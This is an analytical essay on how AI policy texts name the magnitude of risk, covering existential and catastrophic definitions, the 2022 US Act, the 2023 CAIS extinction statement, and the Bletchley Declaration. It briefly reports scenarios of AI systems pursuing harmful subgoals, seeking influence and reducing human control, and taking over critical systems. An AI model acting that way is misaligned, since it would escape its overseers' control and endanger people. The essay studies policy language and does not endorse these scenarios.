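# Existential, catastrophic, severe, systemic: how AI policy texts name the size of a risk

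## What the words meant before AI policy used them

Since 2023, scientists, governments, legislatures and AI companies have written many texts about the harm that advanced AI could do. Most of these texts contain a magnitude term, a word for how bad the harm must be before it counts. An open statement of May 2023 used "extinction", the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk", California's law SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk", and several companies write of "severe harm".

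The word used for the size of a risk can determine which dangers a law requires a company to plan for, and it determines what the signatories of a public statement have claimed. Several of these words were in use before AI policy adopted them, mostly in academic work on threats to humanity as a whole and, from 2022, in an American statute.

### Severity without probability

"Risk" has several meanings even among specialists. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four: an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. In the last sense, if a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the risk is $5,000 per consultation. Risk analysts usually mean this product, according to *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2009).

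When risk is defined as probability multiplied by magnitude, a term like "catastrophic" describes only the magnitude. Baum wrote that global catastrophic risks are those of the highest magnitude "regardless of their probability". A government that signs a text about catastrophic risk has therefore not said that a catastrophe is likely.

*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), counts the first atomic test as an existential risk, even though physicists now know that the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere. Some people had worried before the test that it might, and nobody at the time could rule it out. Bostrom kept his estimate of the odds separate from his definition. In 2002 he thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, without specifying a period. In 2013 he reported 10–20% for the century as a typical estimate, and his definition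 had hardly changed. Legislators who want likelihood to matter must add words for it, as California's did in 2025 with "foreseeable and material".

### Existential risk

Bostrom's 2002 paper defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal. By comparison, a stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable.

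*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) redrew the grid so that scope could extend across generations, and specified that the lost potential was for "desirable future development". In a 2020 book, the philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition to a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

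Extinction meets every one of these definitions, but so do other outcomes. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, lists two that leave survivors, an irreversible collapse of civilization and an inescapable dystopia. Extinction is one of four classes in Bostrom's 2013 scheme. In the other three, humanity never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it in good shape but later ruins its prospects.

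Two totalitarian world governments could kill the same number of people in their first decade, but whether either is an existential catastrophe depends on whether its damage is permanent. If the regime resembles the Nazi one and falls after ten years, Bostrom classes it as a horror that humanity could endure, since recovery remains possible. If its rulers can make it proof against revolt, perhaps through advanced surveillance, and it permanently closes off most of what humanity could have achieved, it is an existential catastrophe, even with billions of people alive under it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses Ord's phrase for this, an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia".

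That makes the term hard to apply while events are under way. In a post on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan noted that Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years and that Soviet and Chinese repression eased after Stalin and Mao died. He asked whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether these cases were accidental. An official judging a world tyranny in its fifth year would have to answer the same question using only a forecast.

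Philosophers accept this difficulty because of how much they think would be lost permanently. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the last outcome prevents the rest of human history. He supposed that most people would disagree. To estimate the loss, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which gives 10^18 years of life, or roughly 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then be worth 10^8 lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people.

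Bostrom states openly that his arithmetic assumes the value of lives adds up and a life counts the same whenever it occurs. *Democratising Risk* objects that defining existential risk by lost value ties the field to one group's value system, and proposes studying the risks separately from the ethics of extinction. People who want such a definition have not settled its details. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether to judge a catastrophe by how the future turns out or by the prospects at the time, and whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value. Legislatures face a more practical problem, because regulating the loss of humanity's potential would require some account of which futures are worth having.

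### Global catastrophic risk

"Global catastrophic risk", another term from the older academic literature, does not require permanent harm. In 2008 Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković published the essay collection that Baum reviewed. The book's website, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses two examples to indicate the threshold. A disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify. One with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, does, even if some region escapes it. The site does not set an exact cut-off between these figures, which differ by a factor of a thousand on each measure.

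Other people soon dropped the gap when they summarized the definition. Baum gave it as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage "or more", which makes the upper example the minimum.

Two AI papers dated 23 September 2025 define "catastrophic" differently from earlier writers and from each other. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a 2023 definition, which requires widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities", or severe disruption of the global social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at about 10% of the world's population, now over 800 million people. It counts people affected rather than people killed, so mass unemployment that destabilized whole economies could meet the threshold without any deaths.

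The papers also disagree about whether catastrophic risk includes existential risk. Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harms from which humanity can eventually recover, which excludes existential harms. When a policy text uses "catastrophic" without defining it, readers therefore cannot tell whether the word includes the end of humanity.

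### The US Act of 2022

"Existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" entered American law before any of the AI statutes that now use terms for the size of a risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 passed as part of that year's defense authorization law, and its definitions are in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*. The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

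Congress thus adopted the philosophers' word but dropped half of its meaning. A permanent world tyranny is an existential catastrophe for Bostrom and Ord, but under the Act it would fit only the definition of a global catastrophe. Congress also left out the figures from the 2008 book. ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) summarizes an earlier Senate bill of the same name as covering events that would "harm, set back, or destroy" civilization. The final text omits "destroy", which probably changes little, since destroying civilization would surely harm it significantly.

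The Act has two further terms, both with lower thresholds. The first, "global catastrophic and existential threats", includes threats that could cause the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". Read literally, that phrase could cover the collapse of one country's power grid, which makes the combined term broader than either of the terms in it. The definition's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and threats from "emerging technologies", but it does not name AI. The second term, "catastrophic incident", requires only extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area".

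The terms carry different duties. For global catastrophic and existential risk, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency had to coordinate an assessment with more than a dozen offices, including the Departments of Defense and Energy and NASA. The Secretary had to report to Congress within a year and must report again every ten years. Under the U.S. Code, each report must contain expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also list possible threats, including very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years.

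The planning duties apply to a "catastrophic incident", the term with the lowest threshold. Officials had to add a strategy for meeting basic needs, such as food, water and shelter, to federal emergency plans. They had to assume that infrastructure was down, that state and local governments were largely out of action, and that the military could do little to help. A national exercise was then to test the strategy.

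The first assessment was due in December 2023, but Homeland Security did not publish it until around the end of October 2024 (The Honest Broker, *Global Existential Risks*, 2024). RAND, a research organization, prepared it under the title *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). Congress had written "existential risk" into a statute with few legal consequences, since the Act gave the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating and facilitating such assessments and reports, and placed no duty on any private company.

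### Four ways to fix a magnitude

Drafters have four ways to settle how large a harm must be, and they can combine them.

A definition can name an end state, as the Act does with human extinction and Ord does with the destruction of humanity's potential. Extinction needs no threshold for the number of deaths, because it means that everyone has died. But an authority can't wait for the event to confirm that the term applied, so it has to rely on forecasts. Calling an end state "unrecoverable" also requires a judgment about the far future.

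A definition can set a threshold, usually in deaths or dollars. Investigators can count both after a disaster, and planners can model them beforehand. But any threshold is partly arbitrary, as the thousandfold gap in the 2008 book shows. A count of deaths and damage also misses other kinds of harm, such as a permanent tyranny that is bloodless and prosperous.

A third way is to describe how the harm spreads. In finance, a bank's failure is called "systemic" when it causes other banks to fail. Two examples from AI policy are the Act's wording on the systemic failure of infrastructure and the part of Chin's definition about disruption of the global order. Such wording covers damage that passes from one system to the next, which a count of deaths at the point of origin would understate, but it doesn't specify how far the damage must spread.

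The last way is to use an adjective and leave it undefined. "Severe", "extreme" and "catastrophic" often appear this way. Parties who disagree about the threshold can all sign, because each can read the word as it likes. The Act's definition of global catastrophic risk is close to this type, since it depends entirely on "significantly" and "consequential enough". That hardly matters for a report to Congress, but it would matter a great deal to a company facing a fine.

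### What a text can make happen

The force of a word also depends on where it appears in a document. Legal and diplomatic documents commonly open with a preamble, which takes the form of numbered recitals in EU laws and findings in many American bills. The preamble gives reasons, and courts may use it to interpret the rest, but duties, powers and commitments normally come from the operative text. A definition has legal effect only through the operative clauses that use the defined word, so if Congress had defined "existential risk" and then never used the term, the definition would not have required any official to act.

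The kind of document limits how strong a word it can use for the size of a risk. An open statement can put a claim on the public agenda and show who supports it. It binds nobody, so its signatories can use a drastic word. A joint declaration by governments is a political promise. Courts ordinarily do not enforce it, but it can lead to further meetings, a shared scientific report or new public institutes. Any of the governments can reject a word, so the declaration's term for the size of a risk tends to be one that all of them could tolerate.

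In a voluntary commitment, a company promises to take steps such as testing a model or delaying its release when a danger reaches a certain level. The company usually sets that level and can change it later. Outsiders can publicly criticize the company if it breaks its promise, and in some countries a regulator may act if the promise misled customers.

Only a statute can bind people who never agreed to it and penalize them for breaking it. Congress used almost none of that power in 2022, when it ordered officials to write reports and plans. Later AI laws place duties on private companies, which can challenge a vague definition in court. This gives legislators a reason to define a risk by the number of deaths and the dollar value of the damage.

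## The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement puts this risk alongside "other societal-scale risks" and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed it. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

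From then on, officials and journalists could attribute the word "extinction" to the people who were building the technology.

### How the sentence came about

The idea came from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher and then a professor at Cambridge, who proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter to draw broader agreement. That April, his *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) had described how the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter when someone asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. Krueger later told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they discussed it.

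Dan Hendrycks, director of CAIS, gave reporters much the same reason. According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about specific risks or what to do about them. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," Hendrycks said, because that "dilutes the message". He told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that people "might object to small details" in a longer text.

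Another purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, according to its preamble, is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take AI's most severe risks seriously. In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Hendrycks told Roose that many people in AI had voiced their concerns only in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. A worried researcher could have kept quiet for years among colleagues who secretly agreed. To end that silence, CAIS needed a list of names more than a detailed argument, and a short text attracts more names.

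CAIS first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's potential harms. The sentence then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and published only the names it considered notable enough. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* later put the total number of signatories at more than 500.

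The list shows that many prominent people accepted the sentence, but it can't show what share of AI researchers did, because CAIS did not sample the field. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign, nor did Meta's other leaders.

### The choice of words

The organizers have publicly explained the length of the sentence, but not why its drafters wrote "extinction" rather than "existential risk", the established academic term. The choice narrowed the claim, because the signatories took no position on existential catastrophes that leave survivors. Newspaper readers also understand "extinction" without a definition. Either could have been the reason for the choice.

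Journalists soon blurred the distinction. Roose's report in the *New York Times* opened with the warning that AI might one day pose "an existential threat to humanity". CAIS was not consistent either. Its preamble to the statement refers to "severe risks", and Hendrycks spoke of a "threat to human existence" in the press release.

The statement calls for mitigating the risk of extinction from AI, so anyone who signed it accepted that some risk exists. But it gives no probability. A person who put the chance at one in a thousand could sign it, and so could Krueger, who told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he considers the end of humanity "more likely than not" on the current trajectory. Even the lower estimate can justify making the risk a priority, because with eight billion people alive it amounts to eight million expected deaths. The two signatories would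 probably disagree, though, about how much society should give up to lower the risk.

The phrase "societal-scale risks" probably came from CAIS, which describes its mission as "reducing societal-scale risk from AI". It has no agreed threshold. The word "other" makes extinction one of these risks, so the phrase covers both a harm that kills everyone and harms that do not. Meyer pointed out that AI's risks don't need to be existential to be societal in scale. His example was social media, which he blamed for weakening social bonds and damaging young people's mental health. He worried more that AI would have a similar slow effect, a danger the statement does not mention.

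The statement compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, both of which the 2022 Act of Congress had already named. Either could happen without killing everyone, so the comparison could mean that the dangers are equally large or that they deserve similar effort. The press release supports both readings. Its headline puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", while Hendrycks argued that the world had cooperated to reduce nuclear risk and should put the same level of effort into AI. He added that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", which suggests that he also chose the example to show the danger of preparing late.

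The sentence does not mention climate change, although climate scientists and the environmentalist Bill McKibben signed it. The organizers do not explain the omission in their accounts. Some supporters guessed that fewer people would have signed if it had named climate change, either because the subject divides Americans by party or because many people would refuse to rank AI beside it. McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped the world might address one of these challenges in time.

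At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, misread the sentence. Two days after its release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he thought belonged in "the same bucket" as AI, and he considered spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction".

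One case is weak evidence about several hundred other signatories, but it does show a drawback of the drafting strategy. A sentence short enough for people with different views to accept was also easy to sign without believing its main claim. Schneier quoted three critics, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought most signatories actually believed runaway AI was still a way off and would require a significant scientific advance. This was their own impression, and it can't be checked against the statement, which contains no date.

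### No cause, no remedy, no responsible party

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the sentence did not identify the particular risks, propose a way to reduce them or name anyone who should do so.

Shortly before releasing the statement, CAIS published a discussion of Bengio's views on how an AI system might come to act against humanity's interests. A malicious person could instruct the system to do harm, its developers could specify its goal badly, or it could adopt harmful subgoals while pursuing an acceptable goal. Competition could also gradually favor systems that behave selfishly. These routes call for different remedies. Restricting who can use a model would hinder a malicious person, but it would do little about a system whose developers had given it the wrong goal. CAIS left these routes out of the statement, so its signatories did not have to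 choose between them.

The phrase "should be a global priority" also does not specify who must act. Governments, companies and researchers could each read it as addressed to someone else, and an executive could sign the statement and still approve the training of a larger model. Meyer suspected that this was a large part of its appeal to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, since the statement advertised the power of their technology without limiting what they could do with it. Hendrycks said he hoped it would inspire "additional thought on policies that could actually reduce these risks".

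Two months earlier, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had taken the opposite approach in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they did not, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. It described the dangers broadly, from propaganda and job losses to "nonhuman minds" that might replace people and a loss of control over civilization.

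The pause letter described the size of the risk loosely. It warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", and it used "potentially catastrophic" for other technologies that society had paused, such as human cloning. The loose wording mattered little because the request did not depend on the size of the harm. A laboratory could tell whether the pause applied by comparing its next model with GPT-4.

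More than 1,000 people signed the pause letter at first, and the total later passed 30,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that the signers included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak but no executives from the major AI companies. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but the one-sentence statement he signed in May had no technical content. Musk and Wozniak did not sign the May statement, while Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, signed both texts.

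Dropping the request for a pause probably explains part of the change in signatories. Executives who agreed to a pause would have had to halt work or explain why they hadn't, while agreeing on a priority committed them to little. Timing also played a part, because in March Hinton still worked for Google and was avoiding criticism of any company while he did.

### Official reactions

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." He added that he had stressed the importance of "guardrails" to AI companies. He did not use "extinction" or any other term for the size of the risk in his own comments.

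In Washington, reporters asked Jean-Pierre about the statement. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that "we must first mitigate its risks" to seize its opportunities. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) contrasted the administration's new tone with her earlier laughter. It also cited the government's 2023 plan for AI research, which called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match people across a wide variety of tasks. The White House had released that plan on 23 May, a week before CAIS published the statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. The plan is evidence that official attitudes were already changing.

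Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, went further than either government in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She quoted the sentence in full and attributed it to leading AI developers, academics and experts. She called for a global framework for AI, built on guardrails, governance and guiding innovation, and proposed an international panel modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The remedy was her own, and many signatories had never discussed it. Governments negotiating a joint declaration at Bletchley Park that November settled on "catastrophic" instead of "extinction".

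Krueger told Mattila that he had hoped for a stronger reaction from governments. He joined the founding team of the UK's AI Safety Institute but soon left, partly because he thought its technical research and safety testing were inadequate for the risk.

### Marketing, capture and the missing mechanism

Many critics suspected the executives' motives. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, had already argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI" served Altman's marketing strategy. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of AI, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff regarded the statement as a bluff and compared the signatories to people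 who shout "hold me back!"

In testimony to the Canadian committee, published by openparliament.ca, Krueger answered this charge by saying that these concerns go back decades, to well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He conceded that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. That history refutes the idea that the companies invented extinction risk as a publicity stunt, though it doesn't show why a particular executive signed in May 2023. Many signatories were professors with no AI product to sell, so a commercial motive could explain only part of the list.

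A related suspicion was regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called CAIS's funding opaque and speculated that the publicity might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper compared this to social media companies such as Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then got "a seat at the table" when legislators wrote it. Regulation can also protect incumbents because a firm with a large legal department can afford a licensing process that might keep a small competitor out of the market. Altman had expressed support for licensing the makers of the most advanced models.

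The sentence contains no request for a license or any other rule, so the suspicion of capture has to rest on what the companies did elsewhere, and that evidence is mixed. DW recalled that Altman had threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the EU's proposed AI law, then partly retracted the threat. OpenAI evidently did not welcome every kind of regulation, but this is still consistent with capture, since a company trying to shape the rules would favor some and resist others.

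Other critics questioned the claim itself. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, replied a week later in *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his education company's newsletter. He respected the scientists who had signed, but wanted a conversation about "realistic risks". Three years later, Mattila made a similar complaint to Krueger. He accepted that a doomsday scenario was possible but said nobody had shown him how it would happen. He also argued that those who want to restrict basic freedoms bear the burden of proof.

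Krueger replied that nobody knows the exact path. He asked Mattila to imagine AI systems that control factories, weapons and the supply of resources people need to survive, and that design new technologies faster than humans can. This is a general reason for worry, but it is far from a causal account that an investigator could test. A research priority needs less proof than a ban, so the missing mechanism was a smaller problem for the 2023 statement than it is for the policies Krueger now supports.

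### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most widely supported objection was that the statement would draw attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that "we should be concerned by the real harms" done by companies in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. Baker listed exploited labor, stolen data, harmful algorithms and AI's use of resources. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that more urgent harms should get more weight even if existing systems will not cause extinction, and Schneier, who had signed the statement, agreed.

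Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once. He told reporters that the choice was "yes/and", not "either/or", and that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as prioritizing them exclusively. The CAIS newsletter supported this with policies that address both present and future harms. One, from the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, would make developers legally liable for harm caused by their systems, whether it involved copyright infringement or a chemical weapon. Another would let people override automated decisions, which could correct a biased decision or stop an autonomous system with dangerous goals.

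These examples show that the two agendas are compatible in principle, but the critics argued that attention is limited. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described rival camps that compete partly by using different vocabularies, such as those of safety, ethics, security and economics. On that view, a politician who adopts the word "extinction" is also choosing which experts to consult.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on public opinion in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* appeared in *PNAS* in 2025 and reports the results. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose their hypotheses after seeing the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk,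 described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, and then reported how much various dangers worried them. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read about catastrophe should worry less about present harms such as bias and misinformation than people who did not.

Hoes and Gilardi found no such drop. The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, but their concern about immediate harms stayed high. Across the experiments, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. At least over a short period, the public's two concerns do not appear to compete in the simple way that the critics feared.

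The experiments do not settle the political version of the objection. Survey respondents can say they are "very concerned" about every danger, but legislatures have limited time for debate and ministries have limited budgets. Reading a few headlines also differs from living through years of coverage in which one subject crowds out another. To find out whether extinction talk displaced work on present harms, researchers would need to track agendas, funding and legislation over time and estimate what governments would have done without that talk. Such an estimate is hard to make because ChatGPT was drawing attention to every kind of AI risk in the same months.

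### From a priority to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

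The 2025 drafters plainly knew the CAIS statement, since their preamble also introduces a "succinct statement" intended to create "common knowledge" among experts and public figures. But they moved extinction into that preamble, where it comes last in a list of concerns, after economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms and national security. A person who thought extinction impossible could therefore sign out of concern for jobs or civil liberties. Signatories had to accept the remedy but could disagree about the danger, the reverse of what the 2023 statement required.

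This arrangement attracted a different coalition. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Wozniak and public figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had served in the Obama and Biden administrations. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed the CAIS sentence but did not sign this one, which would have prohibited a goal that leading AI companies were openly pursuing.

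As in the pause letter, no magnitude term determines what the prohibition covers. Regulators would have to decide whether a system would outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, preferably before it is built, rather than whether a harm is catastrophic or existential.

Krueger's position had moved in the same direction. In January 2026, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger 2026) replaced the "global priority" of his original sentence with an "overriding" one. It also named the remedy that the 2023 text left out, an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

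## The Bletchley Declaration and later summits

On 1 November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint text about the risks of advanced AI. Rishi Sunak's government had invited them to a summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among the parties. New Zealand joined a year later.

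The governments agreed that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from "the most significant capabilities" of frontier AI models. The declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential".

### What changed after the October draft

About two weeks before the summit, Britain sent the other participants a draft. Bloomberg reporters saw the version of 16 October, and Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, quoted several passages from it. The negotiators later replaced these words:

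| Draft of 16 October | Final declaration |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| narrow AI with "dangerous capabilities" | narrow AI with "capabilities that cause harm" |
| "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
| "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

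Britain was already proposing "catastrophic" on 16 October. If it had ever considered asking for "extinction", it had given up the idea by then.

In the central sentence, the change from "significant" to "serious" harm probably makes the harm sound a little worse to most readers. The change from "dangerous" to "significant" capabilities softens the sentence, because a significant capability may be harmless or useful. A model that predicts how proteins fold has a significant capability, and a government with a biotechnology industry to promote might object to calling it dangerous. "Serious" may also have been chosen to avoid repetition, since "significant" would have appeared twice once a drafter had put it before "capabilities".

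The word "dangerous" occurs four times in the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted but never in the final declaration, so somebody evidently removed it.

The biggest substantive change concerns loss of control. The draft described AI systems that might seek influence at people's expense, which is how many of those who fear extinction from AI expect it to happen. The final text refers only to problems of alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. That wording covers both a chatbot that ignores an instruction and a system that seizes power, so governments could sign without endorsing the second scenario. The draft also called misuse and loss of control "the most significant" of the frontier risks, while the declaration calls them only "substantial".

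Milligan and Deutsch could not report who asked for these changes, because their article appeared on 19 October, when officials were still aiming to settle the wording by 25 October. A restricted Council of the EU document dated 25 October, *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States’ positions* (2023), has "Final version of the communiqué" in its title, so the negotiators probably made the changes in the nine days after the draft.

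Apart from Britain, the European Commission is the only negotiating party whose wishes Milligan and Deutsch described. It wanted the text to match the EU's AI legislation, with a focus on cyberattacks and loss of control. It is therefore unlikely to have asked for the deletion of the passage about AI systems seeking influence, although it might have preferred milder wording. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*, mentioned a "flurry of lobbying" before the summit but did not connect it to any particular phrase.

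### How one sentence suited 28 countries

The word "even" puts "catastrophic" at the far end of a range that begins at "serious". A government that mainly feared ransomware could therefore sign the declaration as a text about serious harm, with catastrophe as a remote extreme, while one that feared engineered pandemics could sign it as a text about catastrophe.

Every party to the Bletchley Declaration accepted that the potential harm extends to catastrophe by agreeing to the words "serious, even catastrophic". The wording "serious or catastrophic" would not have committed them to this, because a skeptic who believes that only serious harm is possible could truthfully agree to it.

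The Bletchley Declaration attaches no probability or date to the word "potential". It also does not define "catastrophic", so a government worried about extinction could assume that the word covered it. If a cyberattack shut down a country's hospitals for a week and 200 patients died, signatories could disagree about whether this was a catastrophe or a serious incident, and the declaration gives no way to decide.

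The Bletchley Declaration uses different words for the risks of different kinds of AI. It refers to "significant risks" from AI in general, including AI used in housing, employment and justice. It uses "catastrophic" only for frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models, along with some specialized systems, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A biased hiring program would normally fall outside that definition.

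In the passage on frontier AI, "deliberate or unintentional" corresponds to the two sources of risk named just before, misuse and problems of control. The governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned disinformation, but as an existing risk that AI may "amplify". ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* summarized the paragraph fairly by listing all three as key areas of risk, but left out this distinction.

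### No duty rests on the word

The governments concluded from the sentence about catastrophe that more research is "especially urgent". Sunak described this point accurately when he told reporters that the world's AI powers had agreed on "the urgency behind understanding the risks of AI".

The declaration assigns a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the developers of frontier AI, especially for systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". Potential harm is a much lower threshold than catastrophe, so this responsibility does not depend on the declaration's use of the word "catastrophic". The declaration also encourages developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. The governments resolved to cooperate and to act "as appropriate", and each could still classify risks according to its national circumstances.

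Deseret News noted that the Bletchley Declaration has no means of accountability or enforcement. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2023) records that member states approved it on 30 October in a written vote on "non-binding instruments". Meyer thought the lack of firm commitments was natural in the first declaration of its kind, especially one that had to satisfy "frenemies and outright rivals".

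China and the United States could both accept the word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration partly because calling a risk catastrophic did not oblige either country to do anything differently.

### "Existential for him"

In a speech at the US embassy in London on the same day, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, used a stronger term, "existential threats". She said people often used it for AI-enabled cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed bioweapons "that could endanger the lives of millions", because these could endanger humanity's existence. She agreed that they "demand global action".

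Harris's main point was that other threats, already causing harm, "to many people, also feel existential". *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) gives four examples. A faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his health plan. An abusive partner threatens a woman with deepfake photographs. A young father goes to prison because of biased facial recognition. In the fourth, people can no longer tell fact from fiction, and Harris asked whether that was not "existential for democracy".

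Both of Harris's uses of "existential" depart from the established definitions. A weapon that killed millions would normally cause a global catastrophe, not an existential one. The loss of a health plan harms one man, however badly it ends for him, whereas the established definitions concern harm to humanity.

She was arguing about priorities. Reserving "existential" for threats to everyone implies that a speculative disaster matters more than an actual wrongful imprisonment. By using the word for both, she could define AI safety as covering "the full spectrum" of risk without arguing that extinction was unlikely. But used this broadly, the word no longer separates the two kinds of threat, and officials who write laws or budgets usually have to. Her own office distinguished "potentially catastrophic risks" from "societal harms that are already happening" in a background note for reporters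 (The American Presidency Project, 2023).

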